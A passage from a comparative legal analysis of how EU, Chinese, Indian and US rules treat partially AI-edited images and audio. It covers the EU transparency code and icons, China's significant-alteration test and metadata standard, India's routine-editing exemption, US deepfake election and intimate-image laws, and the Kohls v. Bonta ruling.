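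Meding and Sorge also questioned whether an edit has to be perceptible to a person before it counts. For labels, it now seems that viewers need not notice the edit, but the edit must be capable of giving them a false belief. Tiny differences that a model leaves when it regenerates a file would not matter by themselves.

The guidelines don't classify Best Take itself, so this part of the criticism still holds. The photographer can judge a photo by its occasion, but Google, as the provider, cannot. The Commission's list for providers requires a mark when a face is replaced, but Best Take replaces a person's face with the same face from another photograph, and it is unclear whether the item was meant to cover that.

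### The Code of Practice and its lost categories

Deployers who decide they need a label can follow a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote with support from the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Those that have not signed must show that their own methods are adequate. The code does not define what a deep fake is, although its first draft came close to doing so.

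That draft, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (December 2025), sorted content into two levels. "Fully AI-generated" content contained no authentic human material. "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI work in a way that affected meaning, factual accuracy, emotional tone or other elements that might falsely appear authentic or truthful. Signatories would have had to show the level in their icon.

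The examples of AI-assisted content included specific partial edits, such as object removal, face and voice replacement, and beauty filters that change a person's apparent age or emotional tone. The drafters also listed alterations that seem small but change the context, such as noise removal that makes an interviewee appear to be in a different setting, or a colour adjustment that changes skin tone. The reported changes to Levy Armstrong's photograph, the tears and the darker skin, would have closely fitted these examples.

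The list had a weakness, though, because the drafters presented it both as a way to sort content that already counted as a deep fake and as a guide to which content had to be labelled. A reader who saw "object removal" on it could easily conclude that every removal needed a label, although the heading limited the category to edits that affect meaning or a similar element. The list would also, in effect, have let experts writing a voluntary code decide the scope of a binding law.

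By March 2026 the categories had been removed. The chairs wrote in their introduction to the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) that they had made any measures beyond the Act's obligations voluntary and had left key definitions and exceptions to the Commission's guidelines. Short text such as "Manipulated with AI" became an optional addition to the label.

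The guidelines omit some of the December draft's examples. They treat noise reduction in a radio broadcast as harmless if the words and the speaker's manner stay the same, but don't mention where the speaker seems to be. If a reporter interviews a witness beside a motorway and a tool removes the traffic noise, she may sound as if she were in a studio. The December draft named this as an example of AI-assisted content. A deployer now has to argue from the general principle that context matters, although the radio example seems to support the opposite conclusion.

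The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), followed in June. The only required content of a label on a picture or video is the acronym "AI" in capital letters. Signatories are "encouraged" to add whether AI generated or modified the content and what it changed, such as a face, but the code defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. A signatory could therefore comply by labelling the arrest photograph with just "AI", and viewers could not tell from the label whether the tears, the woman or the whole arrest was invented.

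The rule for audio is slightly stricter. Where appropriate, a spoken disclaimer "will" also state whether the recording is generated or manipulated, and the code uses "will" for mandatory measures. The drafters do not explain why the rule is stricter for audio than for visual media.

The annex offers three free icons: a basic "AI", one with the word "generated" and one with the word "modified". In user tests in several member states, the versions with explicit text, such as "modified", did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Respondents said the wording made the nature of the content less ambiguous. The drafters cite these results as the reason for offering the two worded icons, but they still allow deployers to use the less informative basic one. On this evidence, a deployer with an edited photograph has little reason to choose the basic icon.

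According to instructions that PayTechLaw reproduces, the "generated" icon is for content with no human-made elements apart from the prompt. The "modified" icon is for existing human-made content that partial changes have turned into a deep fake, with manipulated photographs of an empty apartment as one example. The choice of icon therefore seems to depend on the starting material. A photograph that still shows the original scene with one change would then get the "modified" icon, even if a model has regenerated every pixel. An icon does not prove compliance by itself, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*.

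A deployer has to consider both authenticity and truthfulness when deciding whether to label content, but the label addresses only authenticity. The European Commission's code states that disclosure informs people about the artificial origin of content, or the part AI played in it, and is not meant to tell them whether the content is trustworthy.

### Private use, art and edits made without AI

Someone who edits pictures for purely personal, non-professional reasons is not a deployer and has no labelling duty, however misleading the result. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that this could exempt a large share of the people who make and spread AI content on social media. Professional users outside the EU must still label a deep fake if they foresee that people in the EU will see it. The Commission gives posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as an example, which would seem to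 include the White House's post, though whether the EU could enforce the duty against a foreign government is a separate question. Like the marking duty, the labelling duty has an exception for law enforcement.

Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar works have a lighter duty. They must still disclose a deep fake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission's examples include a film with a de-aged actor and a satirical image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so the ordinary duty applies if the audience could be unsure what kind of work it is looking at, or if the deep fake informs as well as entertains.

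The White House's remark about memes would be a weak defence under this test, because the Commission excludes ambiguous cases and the misinformation researcher David Rand found the purpose of the arrest picture ambiguous. Even if the picture were accepted as satire, it would still need a label, and only the label's placement would change.

The code is flexible about where such works carry the disclosure. The European Commission accepts an exhibition leaflet, an entrance ticket or the packaging of a disc. It also accepts end credits, which is odd because the same commitment requires disclosure no later than the viewer's first exposure to the deep fake. If a seventy-year-old is retouched to look young in the opening scene, the end credits disclose this too late to meet that requirement.

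The definition also covers only content generated or manipulated with AI, so Article 50(4) does not apply to tears that an artist paints by hand. Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers manipulated content whatever tool produced it. Its wording differs slightly from the AI Act's, and a commentary on a University of Sydney site criticizes EU law for describing deepfakes in slightly different terms across three acts, twice in the AI Act alone.

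The platform rule covers more techniques but is less binding. It applies to very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, not to the person who made the edit. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that it does not directly oblige platforms to label anything. It lists prominent markings as one measure platforms might take against systemic risks, although the Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend using them. A hand-painted fake on a small website falls outside the labelling provisions of both laws.

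This makes the choice of software legally relevant, and an authority may have to establish what was used. For the arrest photograph, a hidden Google marker provided the evidence of AI. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* had asked in 2021 how an enforcement body would investigate undisclosed deep fakes. The provider's mark supplies some evidence if it survives, but if someone has removed it, the authority still has to show that AI was involved before it can fault the missing label.

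## China's significant-alteration test and India's exemption for routine editing

Chinese law treats a photograph retouched with generative AI as regulated content, then determines what the toolmaker must do. In February 2026, India instead exempted routine editing in its definition of regulated content, so harmless edits fall outside the rules.

### Layers in the 2022 Provisions

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) took effect on 10 January 2023. They govern deep synthesis, the use of generative algorithms to create or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Article 23 lists six groups of technologies as examples. The group for non-biometric features of pictures and video includes "image generation, enhancement, or restoration", so a model that sharpens a blurred shopfront falls into the same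 legal category as one that generates a shopfront. Other groups include editing background sound, the attributes of a voice, and a person's attributes in a picture, which would cover a beauty filter.

The Chinese rules do not cover a slider that brightens every pixel by a fixed rule, because it is not a generative algorithm. Like the EU's rules, they also do not cover edits painted by hand. The Provisions apply only to internet information services, a term that fits an online editor better than an offline desktop program. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lists short-video platforms, AI dubbing and virtual idol apps among the services that may be covered.

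Article 16 requires the provider of such a service to keep logs and to mark whatever its users produce or edit, without interfering with their use of it. The marking requirement applies however small the edit. If a generative model removes the hiss from an interview, the file needs a mark even though every word is the same. The European Commission's list exempts that edit.

Article 17 requires a visible label in fewer cases. It covers only listed services that might confuse or mislead the public. Providers of other deep synthesis services only have to offer a labelling function and tell users that they may use it.

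| Article | What triggers it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The tool edits faces, voices or other biometric information | Prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain separate consent |
| 16 | Users produce or edit any content with the service | Attach a mark that does not hinder use; keep logs |
| 17, first paragraph | A listed service that might confuse or mislead the public | Add a conspicuous label |
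| 17, second paragraph | Any other deep synthesis service | Offer a labelling function and tell users about it |

Article 6 forbids providers and users to make or spread fake news with these services, and it has no exception for labelled fakes.

### What counts as a significant change

For most edits to pictures and sound, the visible label requirement depends on the word "significantly", which the Provisions do not define. The list of services subject to the requirement includes those that edit voices or pictures of people, if they significantly change "personal identification characteristics". It also includes any other service that can generate or "significantly alter information content". Services that edit text or realistic immersive scenes are on the list regardless of how significant the changes are.

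The difference matters for the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest that was altered to add tears to her face. Anyone who knew her would still recognise her, so the edit barely changed the features that identify her. The item on pictures of people lists face manipulation among its examples, but a lawyer could argue that manipulation counts only if it changes who the person appears to be. The closing item would probably still cover the tears, because her expression was a large part of what viewers learned about the arrest from the photograph.

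The legal treatment of beauty filters is as unsettled in China as in the EU. The three main Chinese texts (the Provisions, the 2025 labelling Measures and the technical standard that accompanies the Measures) do not mention beauty filters, so the provider has to decide at what strength a filter significantly changes the features that identify a person.

Article 14's consent requirement, by contrast, has no threshold for how significant an edit must be. AI editing erased Rhiannon Morgan's skin condition from a workplace photograph. Under this rule, the editor should have asked her first, however minor the retouching seemed to them. But the provider only has to prompt the user to get consent, so whether anyone asks her is up to the user.

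Article 17 also describes kinds of service, whereas the EU exemption applies to each output separately. The wording of Article 17 supports two readings. A provider whose app can swap faces might take the cautious view that everything from its face editor needs a label, which leads to more labels. It might equally argue that the words "might cause confusion" require it to assess each result, so that a portrait with one blemish removed would not need one.

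### What the 2025 Measures add

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) made these general duties specific from 1 September 2025. Article 3 defines the content they cover as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other information that AI technology has generated or synthesised. It omits the word "edited", which appears in Article 16 of the Provisions. The Chinese text in 国家互联网信息办公室's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the notice that issued the Measures, also omits it, so the difference is not a translation error.

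This gives providers only a weak argument that all edits are exempt from the new duties. The Measures require visible labels where Article 17 of the Provisions applies and metadata where Article 16 applies, and both articles cover editing. 环球网's *专家解读|给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识*, an expert commentary, describes the Measures as deepening and refining the labelling principles of 2022. The Provisions also rank higher. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them as a formal order (国家互联网信息办公室, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022) but issued the Measures by notice, and a notice would normally be too weak to cancel a duty in an order.

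It is unclear how the rules apply to the smallest edits. "Synthesised" fairly describes a photograph in which a model has filled the gap where a man stood, but it is a strained description of one in which a model has only reduced the noise. Read strictly, the rules might require a provider to mark the noise-reduced file under the Provisions but not to add the metadata that the Measures prescribe. Neither text prescribes another format for that case.

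Article 5 requires the metadata to show the content's attributes, the provider's name or code and a reference number. It encourages watermarks but does not require them. Where a visible label is required, Article 4 also requires it in files that users download, copy or export.

Article 9 lets a provider supply content without the visible label at a customer's request, for example when an advertising agency wants a clean image for a poster. The provider's user agreement must first make clear the customer's labelling duties and responsibilities, and the provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The article waives only the visible label, so the metadata stays in the file. When the agency posts the image on a platform, Article 10 requires it to declare the AI content and use the platform's labelling function.

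### A standard with no entry for edits

The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, 国家市场监督管理总局's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), specifies the form of the labels. An image must carry text at an edge or corner, at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. A video must show its notice in the opening frame for at least two seconds at normal speed. Audio must include either a spoken notice or the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

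The text on a picture must refer to AI and include "generated", "synthesised" or both. China's standard has no label for material that AI has only modified, so a family photograph in which a model replaced one person's face would carry the same words as a picture of a family that never existed. Viewers who see the optional EU icon with the word "modified" can tell that an original existed before the edit.

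The metadata is no more precise about how much AI did. Its main field takes the value 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be and 3 if someone suspects it is, so the value shows only how sure the labeller is. Other fields hold the names and reference numbers of the provider and the platform, and two reserved fields can store security information to protect the file and its label.

The standard also allows only one such entry per file. If somebody runs a photograph through an AI noise remover and then a face swapper, and both tools write the entry, the file keeps only one of them, and the value is 1 whichever tool wrote it. An investigator may be able to establish what the tool did from the reference number and the provider's logs, but a viewer or a newspaper's picture desk cannot.

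An informative annex lists typical uses that call for a visible label, again only if they might confuse the public. For wholly generated material, it adds text-to-image generation, music creation and video generation to the kinds of service named in 2022. For edits, it repeats the old threshold of a significant change to identity features or information content, without explaining what counts as significant.

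### Three notices on the platform

Article 6 of the Measures requires platforms to check what users post. The notice a platform adds depends on the evidence it finds, and the platform must also write the result into the file's metadata.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Matching value in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata identifying the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
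| No such metadata, but the user declares AI content | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

The notice is weaker when it is based on a user's own declaration than when it is based on metadata, presumably because the drafters trusted a toolmaker's record more than a user's word.

A bigger problem is that these checks can undo the separation between marks and labels. If an online AI tool only removes noise from a street photograph, Article 16 of the Provisions requires a mark, but Article 17 probably requires no label. Yet if the provider complies with Article 16 by writing the standard's value 1 into the metadata, the platform that receives the photograph must tell everyone that it is AI-generated. The platform does not apply the significance test, which was meant to keep harmless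 edits free of labels. The provider could avoid this by deciding that noise reduction is not "synthesis" and using a different mark, but its reading of Article 3 could be wrong.

Treating files without metadata as suspect because of traces raises the same risk. Inpainting can leave traces across the whole picture, so a detector could flag a photograph with one speck of dust removed as readily as one with a new face.

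### When a platform flags human work

Article 10 bans anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, and from harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling. The clearest target is a person who puts a false AI label on a genuine recording to discredit it. An accidental error by a platform's detector is less obviously "improper", and the Beijing Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, has decided a case of that kind under contract law.

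A user surnamed Tang posted a text of just over 200 characters. The platform concluded that it contained unlabelled AI-generated content, hid the post and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang sued and won. The court accepted that a platform may use algorithms to detect AI content, but it expected the platform to reasonably explain the result, which it had not done. The court also recognised that a person who types a short post on the spot has no drafts or originals to offer as proof.

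Photographers often keep the camera file, which would seem to put them in a stronger position. For a partial edit, though, the file proves both that the scene was real and that the published version differs from the original. The dispute is then over whether the change was significant rather than whether AI was involved, and the platform notices in Article 6 do not address significance.

Human effort does not settle whether an image needs a label either. In one of the cases in 北京互联网法院's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), the same court held that copyright protected a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The user had chosen the model, written the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted the result, and the court regarded the picture as that person's own original expression. Under the labelling Measures it would still be AI-generated content. A retoucher who directs an AI tool may well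 be the author of the result, but that work does not excuse a missing label.

### Enforcement in 2026

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration required video platforms to offer six labels and to publish a short video only after the uploader had chosen one. The state broadcaster CCTV lists them in *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (央视新闻, 2026): staged or fictional content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion, and "no label needed", which is for genuine records of daily life and is not shown to viewers. When CCTV's reporter tested twelve platforms about a month later, ten offered the six choices, while JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao still published videos with a single click.

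The AI option is worded "contains AI-generated content", which suits partial edits better than the phrases in the standard because it does not imply that the whole video is synthetic. But a parent who posts a real birthday video with AI-cleaned sound has to choose between that label and "no label needed", and the option names do not make clear which applies. A shopping video with an AI background fits two labels.

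Zhang Xiaowen, a commentator for the state-run site China.com.cn, wrote in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026) that the rules target malicious fakery and infringement for profit, not normal AI-assisted creation. That is a plausible account of the regulator's aim, but an uploader whose video lost its reach could not rely on an opinion piece.

*短视频内容标注不规范？* (崔, 2026) reports that by 10 July platforms had removed more than 241,000 short videos, acted against more than 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels over 1.275 million times in about two months. Corrections outnumbered removals by about five to one, so platforms usually fixed a wrong label rather than removing the video. The totals cover all six categories, and the cases that the regulator publicised were staged stories, such as a supposed single father delivering food with his child and a sham rescue on a motorway. Neither the totals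 nor these cases show how officials would treat a slimmed waist or an erased bystander.

Simplified accounts of the rules tend to omit the significant-alteration threshold. Before the Measures took effect, 环球网's state media explainer *法治在线丨9月1日起 这些AI内容必须打标识* stated that all AI-generated or synthesised content must be labelled. That is accurate only if invisible metadata counts as a label, because the rules don't require an on-screen notice in every case. The explainer used a clear-cut example, livestreams selling chilli seeds with what appeared to be AI videos of impossibly heavy crops.

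In September 2026 the broadcasting regulator went further. According to the headline of 澎湃新闻's *广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加标识，严禁AI魔改* (2026), any programme that uses AI must carry a label. Taken literally, that includes a documentary whose sound engineer used AI to remove wind noise. Company rules can be just as broad. 中工网's *AI带货须亮明“身份”* (2026) reports that one short-video platform now requires an AI label on any shopping video made with AI assistance, restricts the distribution of unlabelled ones and requires the AI content to match reality. The accuracy requirement helps buyers more than the label does, since a label alone would not show that a jacket fits better in the video than in real life.

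### India's exemption

On 10 February 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended its rules for online intermediaries, the companies that host or carry other people's content. The amendment is binding and took effect on 20 February. An intermediary that disregards it risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post.

The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, visual or audio-visual content that someone has "artificially or algorithmically" created, generated, modified or altered with a computer resource. Plain text is excluded. The content must appear real, authentic or true, and it must show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a natural person or a real-world event.

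India's definition does not mention AI, so an Indian authority would not have to establish which software an editor used. If an editor had painted tears onto the arrest photograph with an ordinary digital brush, the result could still qualify, although neither the EU's deep fake rule nor China's Provisions would cover it. The definition is also narrower in one way, because it refers to individuals and events but has no separate category for objects. An improved picture of a handbag with nobody in it may therefore fall outside it.

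A proviso excludes three kinds of content from the definition. The exclusion that matters most for partial edits covers "routine or good-faith" editing, formatting, enhancement, technical correction, colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription and compression, if the edit "does not materially alter, distort, or misrepresent the substance, context, or meaning" of the underlying material. The second covers the routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, and teaching or research materials, if no false document or false electronic record results. The third covers the use of computers solely to improve accessibility, clarity, quality, translation or searchability without generating, altering or manipulating any material part of the original.

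India's exemption covers editing that is either "routine" or "good-faith". This helps toolmakers, because software cannot detect good faith but a company can show that noise reduction is routine. Both kinds of editing must also meet the condition about substance, context and meaning. A restorer who invents a face for a blurred stranger in an old photograph could fail that condition, even when acting in good faith.

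The word "context" matters because it most naturally covers edits that leave the main subject alone. Deleting the empty seats behind a politician, which the European Commission's July list seems to exempt, would change the context of the speech and so fail the Indian condition. But a toolmaker cannot learn from the word how to recognise such a case when the user uploads the picture.

The draft that the ministry published in October 2025 did not include the exemption for routine editing. It covered any information altered by computer in a way that reasonably appeared authentic or true, which would have included a cropped holiday photograph. It also required a label covering at least 10% of a picture. The final rules dropped the fixed size and instead require the label to be prominent.

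A tool that creates content covered by the definition must add a prominent label and, as far as technically feasible, permanent metadata or another record of origin with a unique identifier. Large social media companies must ask uploaders to declare synthetic content, check the answer by technical means and display a label. The label and the record both depend on the same definition, so an exempt edit needs neither.

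### A threshold for labels or an exemption in the definition

Both rules depend mainly on a judgement of degree, "significantly" in China and "materially" in India, and neither country sets a numerical threshold. The Indian test is better aimed at deception because it depends on how an edit affects the substance, context or meaning of the material. Part of the Chinese test depends on whether a person's identifying features have changed, which suits face swaps but not edits that give someone a false expression.

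China's and India's rules differ most when the provider misjudges an edit. Suppose a provider treats removing a man from a beach photograph as minor, and the photograph later becomes evidence. In China the file should still carry a mark under Article 16, backed by logs, even though no viewer saw a label. In India the provider that wrongly applied the exemption would have added neither a label nor a mark, so an investigator would have to start by analysing the image itself.

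India's exemption works better when an edit is harmless. If a newspaper reduces the noise in a night photograph, the file does not have to carry a mark that could lead a platform to display a notice telling readers the picture is AI-generated. Under China's broad definition, the file must carry the mark, and Article 6 of the Measures then gives platforms a reason to display the notice.

The fault in the Chinese approach seems to lie in the platform rule rather than the broad definition, at least for pictures. Recording every AI edit would do little harm if platforms could see which edits were minor. The standard's main metadata field already distinguishes three degrees of certainty. A fourth value, for existing content that AI has edited without significant change, would let platforms keep the record and omit the notice.

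## US state laws against deceptive altered media

Many US states have passed laws that punish or restrict altered media because of the false belief it creates, whereas the EU, Chinese and Indian rules mainly concern marks and labels. The person who publishes the media may face prosecution, a court order or a claim for damages, and a visible label is often a defence. Most of these laws protect either elections or people who appear in fake sexual images. California's AI Transparency Act instead puts duties on toolmakers.

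Unlike the EU's deep fake rule, the election laws compared here do not depend on the use of AI, so they can also cover edits made by hand.

### Five election laws

Texas passed the first of these laws in 2019. Section 255.004 of its Election Code makes it an offence to create a deep fake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen, and its maker must have intended to deceive. The definition does not cover photographs or sound recordings.

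Minnesota followed with a criminal law in 2023. The current text, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, covers media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows speech or conduct of someone "who did not in fact engage in such speech or conduct". The depicted person need not be a candidate, so a fabricated endorsement by a local celebrity could count. A first offence normally carries up to 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both. A convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or the office.

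Washington's 2023 law lets a candidate sue over altered media in election advertising, but a disclosure is a defence. New York's 2024 law requires a disclosure on political communications that contain materially deceptive media. California's AB 2839, also from 2024, allowed lawsuits over "materially deceptive content". Counsel Stack's *§ 20012* (2024) defines this as media intentionally created or modified by digital means so that it would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record.

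| Law | What the media must falsely show | Reasonable-person test | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | A real person performing an action that did not occur | None | Intent to deceive, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result |
| Minnesota, current text | Speech or conduct in which the person did not engage | A reasonable person would believe it | Knowledge or reckless disregard, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result |
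| Washington, 2023 | A person's appearance, action or speech that did not occur | It must seem real and leave a fundamentally different impression from the original | Intentional manipulation; no intent to harm |
| New York, 2024 | A scenario that did not occur, or one altered significantly | A reasonable person could not tell it from reality | Actual knowledge that the media is deceptive; no intent to harm |
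| California, AB 2839 as enacted | A candidate or official doing or saying something they did not, or election equipment shown in a materially false way | It would falsely appear to be an authentic record | Knowledge that it is false, or reckless disregard for the truth |

The original Minnesota law covered more people than the current one, including those who "reasonably should know" that an item was a deep fake, according to the court opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Someone who carelessly reposted a convincing fake could have met that part of the test, but a prosecutor must now show at least recklessness.

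Washington's comparison with the original works well for partial edits. A colour correction changes the file but not what anyone concludes from it, so the test excludes it without a special exemption. California nearly adopted a similar test. An April 2024 draft of AB 2839 compared a person's understanding of the altered file with their understanding of the unaltered one (California State Assembly, 2024). The final text dropped this comparison but kept the draft's express exclusion for minor changes.

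### California's exclusion for minor modifications

AB 2839 excludes from its definition of materially deceptive content any media with "only minor modifications that do not significantly change the perceived contents or meaning". Its examples include adjusting a picture's brightness or contrast, removing background noise from a recording, and "other minor changes that do not impact the content".

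The word "only" means that one serious edit takes the whole file outside the exclusion, even if every other edit is harmless. "Perceived" refers to what a viewer sees or hears, so a photograph could still qualify if a model has regenerated every pixel but it looks the same as before. The law refers to contents "or" meaning, so a significant change to either is enough to lose the exclusion. Removing a stranger from a beach scene doesn't change the meaning but arguably changes the contents.

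Both named examples adjust a whole picture or soundtrack rather than replacing part of it, so dust removal, blemish retouching and background extension are covered only if they fall under the general words at the end. Those words are circular because they define a minor change partly as a minor change that doesn't affect the content.

The examples, if read alone, would also excuse some deceptive edits. A campaign could make an opponent look sinister just by reducing the brightness of his face, and an audio tool might remove booing as background noise, making the audience seem quiet. The better reading is that the examples illustrate the first sentence, so a brightness change must still leave the perceived meaning more or less intact, but the law does not state this explicitly.

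The exclusion has little practical effect on most advertisements. Media that doesn't qualify for it violates the law only if it also shows a candidate or official doing or saying something false, and changes to brightness or hiss rarely do that. The exclusion matters more for pictures of voting machines and ballots, where a plaintiff has to show only a "materially false" portrayal that meets the law's other conditions.

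### Real people in altered scenes

Suppose a candidate gives a speech in a half-empty hall, and her campaign publishes a photograph in which an AI model has filled the empty seats. The photograph gives viewers a false belief about her support, but it probably falls outside Minnesota's definition. She did give the speech in that hall and make the gesture shown, so the photograph attributes no false speech or conduct to her. The people in the added crowd don't exist, so they cannot be individuals who "did not in fact engage" in anything. Texas's law does not apply to photographs.

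A prosecutor could reply that addressing a full hall is itself conduct, and that the speaker never did it. But almost any change to a scene can be redescribed this way, and "conduct" would then cover everything in the frame. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The argument has a better chance in California because it would arise in a civil case there, although the plaintiff must still prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

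Laws that depend on what a candidate appears to do can produce odd results when an editor changes backgrounds or objects. If an editor replaces a plain wall behind a candidate with the banner of an extremist group, the picture suggests that he attended its meeting, which is fairly clearly conduct. If the editor adds a pistol to his hand, he appears to be holding it. If the pistol lies on a table behind him, viewers may draw much the same conclusion about him, yet the picture does not show him doing anything he did not do. California's legislators cited a false image of a candidate accepting a bribe as one of the dangers they had in mind. If someone made that image by adding banknotes to a photograph of a real handshake, the law would cover it because the small addition changes what the candidate appears to do.

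Deletions are even harder to fit within these definitions. Removing a disgraced ally from a group photograph hides something that happened but doesn't show any conduct that didn't. New York's definition covers deletions better than the others because it includes real scenarios that someone has altered significantly. Washington's includes a person's appearance, so it would cover false tears whether or not weeping counts as conduct, but it would not obviously cover an altered crowd.

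California's campaign regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, has had to judge backgrounds under a separate rule on disclosing AI in political advertisements. In examples from Norton's *Regulation 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, a genuine image to which AI has added text and a background needs no disclosure, because a reasonable person would not come away with a fundamentally different understanding of it. That is sensible for a decorative backdrop, but it can't settle the case of the extremist banner, where the background conveys the message.

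### One changed region in an intimate image

Larger edits to a photograph usually do more harm, but fake nude images reverse this pattern. A "nudification" tool keeps the face, pose and room from an ordinary photograph and replaces the clothes with an invented body. That one false region causes all the harm, so a rule that gave weight to how much of the photograph was genuine would excuse the worst cases.

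Minnesota's law on spreading intimate deepfakes uses nearly the same definition as its election law. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*, the media must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts an individual's speech or conduct. Unlike the election law, this law does not specify that the individual did not in fact engage in that conduct, so no one has to decide whether standing on a beach in a swimsuit and standing there naked are different conduct. Johnson and Davis's *Act Summary* (2023) describes the law as covering images altered to make a person falsely appear naked or engaged in a sexual act.

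The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 addresses the same problem by defining a "digital forgery" as an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person would find indistinguishable from an authentic one when "viewed as a whole". Publishing a forgery of an adult without consent is a crime if the publisher intends harm or causes it, subject to exceptions such as matters of public concern. Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours.

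The phrase "viewed as a whole" prevents a defendant from relying on small flaws, such as a seam at the neck or a shadow that falls the wrong way, if the image is convincing at normal size. An authentic face and room don't help the defendant either, because the image is compared with an authentic picture of that person in that condition. But the phrase could also help a defendant. If a large caption across the image reads "AI-generated", a viewer who takes in the whole might well distinguish it from a real photograph, even though the person depicted is scarcely less humiliated. Minnesota's definition may have the same weakness, because it also depends on what a reasonable person would believe.

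In May 2026 Minnesota moved from targeting people who spread altered intimate images to a ban aimed at the companies whose tools make them. Under the new definition, quoted in part in a court filing (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), the test is whether a person would believe that "the intimate part belongs to the identifiable individual". The definition drops speech and conduct and covers only the part of the image that the edit changed. Lawmakers approved the ban by 197 votes to 1.

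xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. The state replied that the company had waited until the last minute and that its main alleged injury was financial. A federal court refused a temporary order on 31 July. In September Judge Donovan Frank also declined to suspend the law while the case continues, so officials can fine companies under it, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as reasoning that a company truly afraid of irreparable harm would have acted sooner. Reasoning of that kind leaves the definition itself untested.

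### Kohls v. Bonta

Election laws have met more resistance in court because they restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. The YouTube satirist Christopher Kohls challenged California's AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, the day the governor signed it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. He had published a parody advertisement in which an AI voice imitates Kamala Harris. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, another humorist, later joined the case.

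In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on 29 August 2025 for the plaintiffs challenging California's AB 2839. He accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But a law that restricts speech based on its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and he held that AB 2839 did not.

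The judge objected to several parts of the law, first to the requirement that content be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects. He treated this as viewpoint discrimination because it penalised damaging fakes but not flattering ones. He also found it too vague, because an invented clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel everyone else. He did not read the law as covering flattering fakes, though it referred to harm to "a candidate" and a fake that flatters one contender might harm the rival.

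Mendez also thought the definition of materially deceptive content was too broad. California argued that it covered only media that pose as authentic records, which satire does not do. Mendez pointed out that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and that the state had earlier argued that a voter might believe the Harris video. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video. Mendez reasoned that if the state could not classify the video that started the case, citizens could not be expected to know what the law covered.

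California compared AB 2839 with the old rules against defamation and fraud. The judge replied that only people who have been harmed can sue for defamation, whereas AB 2839 let any recipient of the content sue, and that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie. The state also defended the compulsory label on satire as a disclosure like those required by campaign finance law, and offered to give up the label's font-size rule. The judge answered that the required text would fill the screen in many videos and "would kill the joke". Without the font-size rule, the law would still single out satire for labelling while imposing no requirement on more harmful fakes.

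The opinion does not discuss the exclusion for minor modifications, understandably, since a cloned voice reading an invented script is not a minor modification. The case therefore offers little guidance on how courts would treat a retouched photograph. The narrower laws that Mendez suggested would not help much with partial edits either. One would cover only demonstrable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, which an altered picture of a rally does not contain. The picture's subject would have to rely on defamation or privacy law.

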